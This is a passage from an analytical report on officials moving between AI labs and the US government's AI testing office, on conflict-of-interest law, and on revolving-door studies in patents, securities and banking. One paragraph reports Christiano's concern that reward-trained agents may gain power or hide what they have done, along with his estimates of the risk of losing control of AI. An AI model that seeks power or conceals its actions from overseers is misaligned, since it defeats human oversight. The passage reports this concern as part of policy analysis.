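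The testers may well have believed that, but the public heard it from the company they had tested. Without a report from CAISI, outsiders could not see what the researchers had tried, how long they had spent, or whether they had any reservations. In 2024, by contrast, the institute itself had described the weaknesses it found in Claude. Although the director had no lab ties, a lab still became the main public source for the government's opinion of its own safeguards.

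Fall resigned in July. The department confirmed this but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. Financial Express, citing Axios, reported that his appointment had always been meant to be temporary. If so, his exit was less of a break than the headlines suggested, though the department did not mention a short term when it announced him as the next director in April.

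Arvind Raman became acting director of CAISI while continuing to run NIST, its much larger parent. He is an engineer and a former dean at Purdue University, and had been sworn in as NIST director three weeks earlier. NDTV noted that the White House had left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, although the Commerce Department was taking part.

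### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the committee can stop the release of a model. Christiano would also attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer.

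Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his work for CAISI in the past tense, but the OpenAI Foundation wrote that he "is" a senior adviser there. A footnote added that, as an adviser, he would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations", which would be unnecessary if he had left.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years. He called these subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. He wrote that most people could die if humans lost control of a superintelligent system.

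Christiano's argument began with the automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this could happen within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Each improvement would then give a company more and better automated researchers, which could find the next improvement. Six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. He acknowledged that the evidence was very uncertain, and that a shortage of computing power or diminishing returns might slow progress.

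Christiano also worried about how companies train AI agents. Developers reward an agent for succeeding at tasks, and it may learn to seek the reward in ways they did not intend, such as gaining power or hiding what it has done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this was more than a theoretical possibility. Faster progress would make the problem harder to solve and the consequences of failure worse.

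He did not think the AI industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining OpenAI because he believed it could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He added that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

The statement is some evidence against the conflict reading, because someone who wanted to please OpenAI had no need to publish it. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Christiano was not telling the company anything it refused to hear. OpenAI's chief scientist had recently published similar worries, which Christiano cited with approval. The statement fits the shared assumptions reading at least as well. It is more useful as a baseline that readers can compare with his votes, if those ever become public, and with what he writes after a few years on the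 board.

### Section 208 and the limits of recusal

The main American law on financial conflicts, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which the employee knowingly has a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The law covers temporary advisers as well as permanent staff, and it applies even if the advice was unbiased and nobody made money from it. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the offence was wilful.

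The statute treats the interests of close family, business partners, and present or prospective employers as the employee's own, along with those of any organisation the employee serves as an officer, director or trustee.

Christiano came under section 208 whether or not he owned OpenAI shares, because he is a director of the Foundation, which owns a large stake in the company, and the law treats the Foundation's financial interest as his. The ethics regulations count a board seat as employment for this purpose, so the restriction should have begun when he and OpenAI started to negotiate, not when they announced the appointment. The date of the first talks is not public, as with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Matt Clifford in London.

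The law applies only to a "particular matter", which includes a contract, a test, or a rule aimed at a small and identifiable group of companies, but not broad policy that affects the whole economy. The matter must also affect the financial interest directly and predictably. An agency can grant a waiver if it decides that the interest is too small to influence the employee's work, and it must give a copy of the waiver to anyone who asks. No waiver for Christiano is publicly known. His recusal exceeds the statute's requirements in some respects but may not meet them in others.

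| Work at CAISI | Does section 208 forbid it? | Do the published recusal terms cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an OpenAI model | Yes, in almost every case | Yes |
| Testing a competitor's model | Only if the result would directly affect OpenAI's finances | Yes |
| Advising on a standard for all frontier labs | Probably, if it would directly affect their costs or sales | Only if it counts as an "OpenAI-related matter" |
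| Helping to choose the staff who run tests | Usually not | No, on a literal reading |
| Basic research on how to measure a danger | Usually not | Unclear, because it may feed into evaluations |

Excluding Christiano from all evaluations is sensible, because a harsh report on Claude might help OpenAI almost as much as a favorable report on ChatGPT. But it also means CAISI can't use most of his expertise, since the office exists largely to evaluate models and he is one of the people in the world best qualified to do it. He can still help with recruitment, explain past decisions to new managers, and perhaps advise on research, which has some value in an office that has lost two directors in a year.

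Recusal also does not address what Christiano already knows. Companies give CAISI unreleased models to test, and during his time there he worked on evaluations of frontier models, including their abilities that matter to national security. He may know how a competitor's model performed and how the government looks for dangers. Criminal law forbids federal employees to reveal companies' trade secrets, but he will still remember which methods caught a problem, and it would be hard for him to sit on a safety committee without drawing on that experience. OpenAI could use his knowledge of testing to make its models safer, which would be good for the public, but also to prepare for the government's tests.

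His colleagues are in a difficult position too. The office had only about a dozen staff in 2024, so a researcher who evaluates an OpenAI model may have learned the method from him, and he now helps to oversee the company. This is awkward even if nobody applies pressure. A large regulator could give the work to a team that had never met him, but CAISI probably could not.

The footnote in OpenAI's announcement applies only to Christiano's work for the government. It leaves open whether he will stay out of the committee's decisions about CAISI, such as whether to give it a model early or how to respond to its findings. If he had no government post, he could reasonably take part in those decisions and would be a useful advocate for outside testing. While he holds both jobs, the company's interest and the office's could differ, for example over how long to delay a release for testing.

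Leaving CAISI would have been cleaner, and Christiano had done the equivalent when he left Anthropic's Trust in 2024. His recusal is strict enough that OpenAI is unlikely to get favourable treatment through him, but it leaves him so little to do that it is hard to see why he would keep the government post. He wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". CAISI is one of the few bodies able to check these, and he can no longer help with most of that work.

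### An office without a permanent head

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the renamed CAISSI still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, the maximum the Senate majority leader announced for the institute in March 2024, when there were fewer and much less capable models to test. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support, so it is probably not trying to avoid scrutiny, though it may also prefer a federal tester to differing state rules.

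The report also says that CAISSI staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect people still at CAISSI. The White House did not answer specific questions about the office, but said in a statement that the president's new Super Intelligence Force would ensure continued American leadership. The claim about informal reporting rests on the two unnamed officials, while anyone can confirm the vacancy and the absence of new reports from CAISSI's public record.

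Before CAISI stopped publishing, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that the White House was reining it in on national security grounds. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the office of Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, responds to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. It connects those reports with an executive order of 2 June, which told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking skills. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

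Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible. There is a good case for some secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. That case is stronger for methods and working exploits than for a summary of whether a model's safeguards worked.

Replacing Burns does not appear to have made the office more independent. Fall and Raman had no reported ties to the labs, so they had less reason than Burns to favour Anthropic or OpenAI. Yet the office reportedly lost its freedom to publish under Fall and has not regained it under Raman. The change of leadership probably did not cause this loss. The reported grounds for it were national security, and a former Anthropic employee is unlikely to have had more success in resisting the White House, given its quarrel with the company.

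An official's past employer can affect how strictly he judges that company, but it has little effect on whether a minister can remove him or the White House can tell him to keep quiet. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped the government would appoint "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the office prominence and perhaps a larger budget. With more money, the office could run more tests and still be unable to publish an inconvenient result.

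CAISI's later public reports do not show whether the office became less lenient towards the labs. It published assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and Budd praised its work on security flaws in DeepSeek. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI did not need a company's permission to test them, and finding faults in them does not harm any American lab. Similar reports on American models would be better evidence.

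Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent firms that examine their safety practices. The Associated Press noted that the companies can limit those firms' access and drop their evaluations. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role government testing plays if the labs also arrange their own evaluators. As long as CAISI publishes nothing, the public gets most of its information about American models from the labs and the evaluators they admit, and cannot check whether government testers are stricter now than they were in 2024.

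## Former Biden and Trump officials at OpenAI and Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra were two of many Biden officials who moved to AI companies. In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that tracks the corporate ties of federal officials, published a list of more than 100 former senior members of the Biden administration who worked in the AI industry. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, more than any other company. Anthropic had hired 14 and Meta nine. The same year, OpenAI and Anthropic also hired several people who had worked for President Trump.

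### How the Revolving Door Project counted

The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists people who worked in the executive branch under Biden and now work for an AI company or sit on its board. The project says its staff found them through targeted searches, judged seniority from each person's title and duties, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. The list had 98 names on 3 August and more than 100 a week later.

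The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) defines the AI industry broadly, including chipmakers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and investment firms that back AI start-ups. It lists 48 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the data company Palantir combined, fewer than half of its total. Some of the listed jobs have little to do with influence over AI policy. For example, one of the nine people at Meta manages a child safety project.

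The strongest examples are people whose new jobs match their old ones. Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz both went to OpenAI after working at the federal office that subsidises chip factories, where Dwyer directed the building of a $39 billion investment portfolio and Schwartz led the national security division. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official for special operations, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security and now leads Anthropic's work for civilian federal agencies.

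The list of names cannot show whether AI companies hire unusually many officials, because the Project did not count officials who went to banks, law firms or universities, or those who joined technology companies after earlier administrations. An American president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, so even if everyone on the list had been a political appointee, they would make up about 3 per cent of that number. The share may be far higher among officials who worked on chips or cyber security.

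Timing alone could also produce a long list, since thousands of officials needed new jobs in January 2025, just as AI companies were growing very fast. The Project concedes that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out career officials who had planned to stay, but argues that they could have found work elsewhere, so it is "revealing" when they choose to help AI companies build political power. Without knowing what other offers they had, it is hard to agree that the choice reveals much.

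### Hires from the Trump administration

Anthropic appointed at least two former Trump officials between January and early October 2026, and OpenAI at least three, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board. Sihao Huang joined its staff, and Eastmoney describes the post as head of frontier compute strategy.

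Dean Ball, a co-author of Trump's AI Action Plan, started at OpenAI on 6 July. He had been a senior adviser at the White House science office and was well known for a newsletter that criticised both the government and the industry. According to the Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, his new team will work on public proposals, such as draft legislation, and on how OpenAI governs itself. He reports to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who said that they "won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing". Ball told Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that a frontier lab was a new kind of institution and that he wanted to help shape it. He has also kept a fellowship at his think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, according to its *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), so readers of his work there need to know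 that OpenAI employs him.

Thomas Lind, former head of policy for the national cyber director, also went to OpenAI. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that his planned exit would further deplete the administration's technical staff. In November, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier.

### What hiring from both parties suggests

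Most of these people came from the Army, special operations, the White House or chip subsidy programmes, not from the charities and research groups that Open Philanthropy funded. Chhabra, who had worked at CSET, is an exception. The labs do not seem to choose people for government-facing jobs mainly for their beliefs about AI risk, and hire for them much as a large defence contractor would. The same may not be true of the staff who write safety policies, many of whom did come through the older network.

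Companies could hire from both parties for officials' knowledge or for their access, and the timing of some hires helps a little in telling which. Anthropic hired several Biden officials early in 2025, when their party had just lost power, so they were a poor choice for gaining quick access to the White House. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the hires aggravated people who worked on AI in the Trump administration. By June, after months of searching, Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. It seems to have concluded that it needed access as well as expertise.

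OpenAI hired from both parties sooner. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration* described a policy team with two former aides to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham alongside Dwyer and Schwartz. In September 2026, OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader, for policy work in the Northeast. It also hired a Republican with ties to the speaker of Georgia's House for the Southeast (Axios, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, 2026). Two days before the November midterm elections, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a policy campaign for a Congress in which Democrats would probably control the House. This planning around elections suggests that OpenAI values relationships as well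 as knowledge.

Driscoll fits the access explanation less well. He left after months of tension with Pete Hegseth, who runs the department OpenAI would most want to sell to, so he would be an odd choice to represent the company there. He may be more useful for what he knows about how the Army buys software. Expertise is an even more likely reason for hiring the recruits from American intelligence agencies described in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin 2026). Their job is to keep foreign spies out of the labs, which requires no influence over American officials.

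### What section 207 forbids

The main law on what American officials may do after they leave government is section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a criminal statute. It mainly bars former officials from any "communication to or appearance before" federal officials "with the intent to influence" them on certain matters (OpenJurist, *18 USC 207*). The NRC's *Key Elements for 18 U.S.C. § 207(a)(1) and (a)(2)* (2021), a checklist from the nuclear regulator, adds that those two provisions cover only contact made on behalf of someone else.

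| Whom the ban covers | What it forbids | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who worked personally and substantially on a matter between the government and specific parties | Contacting a federal agency or court for someone else about that matter | For life |
| Anyone who was officially responsible for such a matter in their last year of service | The same | Two years |
| Senior officials | Contacting their old department for someone else to seek action on any subject | One year |
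| Very senior officials, such as cabinet secretaries | The same, and contacting certain top officials in any department | Two years |
| Senior and very senior officials | Representing, aiding or advising a foreign government or party in order to influence American officials | One year |

The lifetime ban covers matters with named parties, such as contracts, licences and investigations. It does not cover legislation or industry-wide policy, so Ball can lobby for or against the AI Action Plan he helped write. The one-year ban on senior officials does cover general policy, but only when they raise it with their old department. Neither ban stops a former executive branch official from lobbying Congress for an American company. Former members of Congress and their senior staff have their own cooling-off periods, which the Congressional Research Service (2007) explained after Congress tightened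 them.

Advice behind the scenes is generally lawful because the adviser contacts no official. Congress restricted aiding and advising foreign governments as well as representing them, but it chose a narrower rule for domestic employers, and that rule is less likely to deter recruits.

Driscoll left his post as Army secretary in September 2026. Because a service secretary counts as a senior official, he may not ask the Army for anything on OpenAI's behalf, such as a purchase, until September 2027. The ban probably extends to the rest of the Defense Department. The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) reported that he would engage with government officials and help OpenAI's teams understand what national security organisations need. He can still lawfully talk to a senator or the State Department.

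Driscoll can start work inside the company at once. He can explain how the Army tests software, who decides, and what a bid should emphasise, as long as he reveals nothing confidential. A colleague can then call the Pentagon, provided Driscoll does not intend officials there to attribute the message to him. A stricter 2017 law on lobbying by the most senior former Pentagon officials may limit him further.

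OpenAI's chief executive linked the hire to helping other countries adopt AI. Driscoll is allowed to advise an allied defence ministry on how to use OpenAI's models, but for a year he may not help that ministry persuade American officials to, for example, approve an export.

In *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, Rogelberg (2026) noted that Driscoll had pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of having its own built. OpenAI stands to gain from that change, as does every other software company. The lifetime ban does not cover the change because it was a general policy. If Driscoll had worked personally on a contract with OpenAI, he could never represent the company to the government about that contract, but nothing public shows that he did. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI hires such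 people to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business there, and Section 207 permits both aims.

### Critics on the left and right

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's chief adviser on AI until 2026, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture. An essay by its co-founder Jack Clark, which warned about unpredictable AI systems, had angered him. Sacks called it "fearmongering" that damaged start-ups, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*. On this view, Anthropic frightens people into supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and former Biden officials are well suited to help because their administration spent years drafting AI rules.

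The Revolving Door Project thinks the companies want the reverse, "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts". It argues that a future Democratic administration should not give these people senior posts, especially in AI policy or purchasing. It has criticized Trump's officials too, profiling Ball in a series on "AI villains".

Sacks expects the hires to produce more rules, and the Project expects fewer. The two labs' records suggest that the officials themselves cause neither effect. Anthropic opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025, while OpenAI, by the Project's account, has pushed hard for federal law to override them. The companies took opposite sides on a major question in American AI policy even though both had recruited from the same administration. The most likely explanation is that former officials mostly serve their employer's strategy. If so, they don't control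 the companies, but they could still make their employers' lobbying more effective, as the Project worries.

The labs respond that they need people who understand government. When Anthropic hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a spokesperson cited his wide government experience and his knowledge of AI. Oren Cass, a friend of Cuéllar's who founded a conservative think tank, told Reuters that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the Trump administration's positions, Business Standard reported. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models showed that the need is real. Former officials can help a company comply with orders and get them changed, and usually the same person does both.

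The Project's remedy could also hurt governments by bringing back the shortage of expertise they faced in 2023. Having officials recuse themselves from decisions about a former employer, and from contracts it might win, would address much of the concern while excluding fewer people.

### What data would settle it

A better dataset would start with everyone who left a senior post, wherever they went next. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for moves between companies. It drew on about 535 million employment records from 58 countries and counted a move whenever someone's consecutive jobs were at different parent companies. A move counted as AI talent if the title or description of the job the person left matched a dictionary of 213 AI terms, and all other moves served as the comparison group.

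In 2022, the top tenth of companies by hiring received 73 per cent of the AI workers who moved, up from 56 per cent in 2010. For other workers the figure was about 83 per cent, so AI hiring had become more concentrated but was still less concentrated than the hiring of other workers. The Revolving Door Project's list has no comparison group of this kind.

Li and colleagues also measured whether AI workers moved between two sectors more often than expected. They calculated the expected flow by distributing the AI workers who left a sector across destinations in the same proportions as the sector's other leavers. Their score is the observed flow minus the expected flow, divided by the square root of the expected flow.

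The same calculation would work for officials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 senior officials left the Biden administration and 100 of them joined AI companies. If 3 per cent of comparable officials from earlier administrations had joined technology companies, the expected number would be 60 and the score about 5.2, well above normal. If 5 per cent had, the expected number would be 100 and the score zero. The Plum Book, the government's published directory of political posts, would supply many of the names, and online profiles would supply their next jobs. Repeating the calculation for Trump's officials would show whether the labs hire evenly from both parties.

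An unusual rate would still not show that anyone had done a favour. To test that, researchers could compare the decisions officials made before joining a lab with those of colleagues from the same office who went elsewhere. Evidence that the future lab employees had favoured that lab more in contracts, tests or enforcement would support the conflict of interest reading. If both groups had treated the lab alike, shared assumptions or good judgement would be more likely explanations.

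Researchers could study what a company gains after a hire by using another method from Li and colleagues, who matched companies that rose sharply in the hiring network with similar companies that had not. Over the following years, the risers' market value was about 10 per cent higher than their matches'. Researchers could likewise compare a lab's contracts from an agency, before and after it hired someone from that agency, with those of a rival that hired nobody from it. Li and colleagues warn that better prospects may attract both workers and investors. Similarly, a lab may hire a defence official because it already expects a defence contract.

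Their data are not enough to answer the question about OpenAI and Anthropic, because they cover only listed companies from 2010 to 2022 and exclude government agencies. Records of moves are also less complete after 2022. Even complete data would include only 36 former Biden officials at the two labs, by the Project's count, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Researchers would probably have to pool data from many technology companies and several administrations.

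## What studies of banking, patents and lobbying measured

Nobody has measured whether staff movement changes how governments oversee AI. The best evidence comes from older fields, where economists have matched the careers of patent examiners, securities lawyers, bank regulators and congressional aides to their decisions or earnings. The results conflict, partly because the jobs studied gave officials very different opportunities to do favours.

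### How the hope of a job could change an official's work

An official who wants to work in an industry might go easy on a company that could hire him. Economists call this a quid pro quo, or rent-seeking. It needs no agreement, since people tend to avoid annoying a prospective employer.

The same hope of being hired could make an official tougher. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls this the "human capital" hypothesis. If employers pay for expertise, officials gain by learning to build difficult cases, and winning one shows employers their skill.

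Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, describe a possibility they call "regulatory schooling". Officials may favour complicated rules because companies will later pay more for someone who understands them. The public is then harmed by needless complexity rather than leniency. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish these officials from those proving their skill, because both look strict.

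### Patent examiners and their future employers

The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how much the patent should cover, and supervisors mostly approve those decisions with little checking. Many examiners leave after a few years for the law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a law firm may start a former examiner at $100,000, or up to $160,000 with a law degree.

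Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million patent decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. They describe each decision with the equation y = θx + η + ε, where y is the protection the examiner grants and x is how much the examiner wants to work for the firm. Together, η and ε are the protection the examiner thinks the firm deserves, and η is the part that may also make the firm attractive as an employer. Favouritism means that θ is greater than zero. η makes favouritism hard to identify, because an examiner who admires a firm's work might approve more of it and also apply for a job there without favouring the firm.

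Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how each patent examiner treated a future employer with how the same examiner treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated that employer. Each specialist unit assigns applications roughly at random, so examiners could not pick the easy ones. Examiners approved 63 per cent of applications on average, but their approval rate was between 8.5 and 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them, depending on which factors the comparison controlled for. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, and its margin of error runs from about 3 to about 14 points.

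Admiration for a firm does not easily explain the other findings. Examiners were also about five points more lenient towards other law firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, where they might well have applied for jobs. Their leniency towards future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years. Examiners who later left approved more applications from firms near their old college, where they were also more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed showed no such preference.

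The favoured patents also seem to have been worse. They received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of an invention's importance, and they were broader. Examination normally adds about 65 qualifying words to a patent's broadest claim, but it added about 12 to 14 fewer when the firm later hired the examiner.

Tabakovic and Wollmann's working paper on patent examiners has not been peer reviewed, and its evidence doesn't rule out that examiners came to trust particular firms through dealing with them. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that anyone made an explicit deal, and they warn against concluding that governments should ban examiners from moving to firms. Outside the cases that seemed to get favourable treatment, patents granted by the examiners who left were cited slightly more than their colleagues' patents, so a ban might keep good examiners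 from applying.

### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

Evidence from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, mostly favours the idea that officials prove their skill. A study by deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of them left for private law firms.

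The team measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. In cases with damages, lawyers who later joined private firms won more than their colleagues, but they did about the same on the other two measures. The difference was larger among lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. When the future employer was at the 75th percentile for this specialism rather than the median, damages were 28 per cent higher, and the chances of criminal proceedings and of charges against the chief executive were each about 7 per cent higher.

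There were some signs of favours. SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, or if their future employer already had many former SEC staff.

The data also include a smaller sample of lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms. They were neither tougher nor softer than the rest. Of the groups in these studies, they are the closest comparison to people like Geoffrey Irving, who left a lab for a government institute.

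The main weakness is that the sample includes only cases the SEC brought. An official who wanted to help a company could do more by never opening a case, and the SEC does not publish a list of investigations it dropped. The team indirectly checked for this using cases that attracted heavy press coverage, which would have been hard to drop quietly, and found no difference. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg of the watchdog POGO called the work valuable but said his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive in *Revolving Elites*.

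According to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition and regulation, the door between the SEC and firms that sue companies on behalf of investors "does not revolve". These firms need similar skills to defence firms and can earn as much per lawyer as the leading ones. If employers paid only for skill in building cases, some SEC lawyers should end up there. Defence firms may value something more specific, such as knowing how SEC staff think or whom to call.

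### Bank regulators

Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators over 25 years. They measured how strict regulators were by counting the most severe formal orders against banks in each state and year. More regulators left for the private sector when there were more orders, the opposite of what the researchers expected if regulators traded leniency for jobs. More people also joined the regulators at those times, and the effect on joining was about six times as large as the effect on leaving. The pattern held when comparing states within the same year.

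This fits the idea that officials gain from complicated rules, but it is weak evidence for it. The study did not measure complexity, and severe orders are most common when banks are failing, which is when regulators need more staff and banks need people who understand regulators. That demand could produce the whole pattern even if no official changed a decision. Lucca and colleagues call their test naive, and it cannot link a departing regulator to a decision about the bank that hired them.

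The figures on which regulators leave are firmer. The median stay in the sample was six years, and regulators with a postgraduate degree stayed about two years less than others. About 88 per cent of people who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with about 64 per cent of those who started two decades later.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied firms that hire former regulators. Its sample covered 994 listed financial firms, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, and 31 per cent of them had a director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator. In the quarter after a firm hired one, its firm-specific share-price volatility was lower by about 7.5 per cent of its average. The firm also borrowed less relative to its size. Neither change followed when the new executive came from an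 agency that did not regulate the firm.

Shive and Forster also call this "schooling", but they mean that firms hire former regulators for their expertise, not that regulators complicate the rules. They found little evidence of lighter enforcement or smaller fines in the two years before and after a hire. They could see only public penalties, so they conclude just that any favours were not flagrant. A firm may also have hired a former regulator because its supervisor had already told it to reduce risk, so the hire itself may have changed little. Share prices rose by 0.6 per cent on average when firms announced such hires, so investors valued them, but the rise doesn't show whether they valued the expertise or the contacts.

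### What lobbyists sell

The studies of lobbyists measure what people's contacts are worth after they leave government. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) used data from 1998 to 2008 to measure how the revenue of lobbyists who had been congressional aides changed when the politician they had worked for left office. A lobbyist still knows how Congress works after a senator retires, so a sudden fall in revenue would show that clients had been paying for access to the senator.

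Revenue fell by 24 per cent, or about $182,000 a year at the median, for the 88 lobbyists who had worked for a senator who then left office. They were compared with lobbyists linked to politicians of the same party and chamber who stayed. Revenue was steady until the senator's exit, dropped within six months, and was still about 20 per cent lower three years later. Lobbyists whose senator had sat on the Finance Committee lost 36 per cent, while those whose senator had sat on neither Finance nor Appropriations had no detectable loss. The average effect in the House of Representatives was much smaller and could have been zero.

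The dollar figure is a fall in contract value, not in lobbyists' pay. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues credited the full value of a contract to every lobbyist named on it. They also had no direct evidence that clients got the policies they wanted.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) examined whether expertise matters in lobbying as well as connections. It identified about 37,000 lobbyists, and treated campaign donations as a sign of contact with a politician and work on a narrow range of subjects as a sign of expertise. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, the lobbyists connected to that politician tended to start working on defence too, whereas a specialist in health policy would have stayed with health.

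But politicians listened to specialists. Among the lobbyists connected to a politician, experts were more likely than non-experts to belong to the other party. Clients paid extra for both expertise and connections, though the premium for connections was more consistent. The connections premium rose when a lobbyist's party took power, but specialists earned no more when their subject became urgent in Congress. Donations are an imperfect measure of contacts, and someone who works on only one subject is not necessarily an expert in it.

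### Examiners inside banks and evaluators inside labs

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment. Banking offers a precedent, as American regulators have long kept teams of examiners inside the largest banks.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review how it had supervised banks. Beim's 2009 report, which drew on interviews with about two dozen people, described a culture in which staff were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up or disagree with colleagues. One interviewee said he had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim had no comparison group and did not measure how deference affected decisions, so his report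 is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the statistical studies. But it describes how examiners come to see a bank's point of view without a job offer, which those studies could not do.

Regulators try to limit this by rotating examiners, and generally keep a lead examiner at one large bank for no more than about five years. Federal law also imposes a one-year cooling-off period, which Lucca and colleagues mention, before senior examiners may take pay from a bank they oversaw. Rotation breaks up friendships, but each new examiner has to learn the bank's systems and depends on its staff to explain them.

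Rotation would be harder to copy at the labs. Few organisations could supply evaluators, and an evaluator who moved from examining Anthropic to examining OpenAI would bring knowledge of a competitor's unreleased models. Rotation would also do little to reduce evaluators' hope of a job at a lab, because someone who has finished examining one lab may next want to work at another. A one-year ban on joining any lab the evaluator has examined would be easier to run.

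Unlike a bank, which cannot send its examiners away, a lab can limit or end outside evaluators' access unless a contract or law prevents it, so evaluators have a reason to be tactful even if none of them wants to work there. Credit-rating analysts resemble these evaluators more closely than bank examiners do, because they work for private agencies that are usually paid by the companies they rate. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite two studies which found that analysts gave higher ratings to companies that later hired them, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. One also found that these analysts were more accurate overall. If outside evaluators behaved the same way, the bias would be modest but would probably affect the verdicts that matter most to the labs.

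### Which results carry over to AI

The patent and SEC results may be compatible, because SEC lawyers' work is more visible than patent examiners'. Examiners make many obscure decisions with little review, so few people are likely to notice leniency. SEC lawyers argue a few cases in public, where toughness can build a reputation. This explanation is tentative, since the two agencies also differ in other ways. It agrees with CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), which argues that the effect of revolving-door moves varies with the agency.

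At the AI institutes, a published report that a model's safeguards failed resembles an SEC case, because it shows employers the skill of the staff who broke them. Deciding which dangers to test for, and how soon to stop testing, is more like a patent decision. The American office has reportedly stopped publishing, so its staff have lost their best chance to impress employers by being tough.

| Result elsewhere | What it depended on | Does it carry over to AI? |
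|---|---|---|
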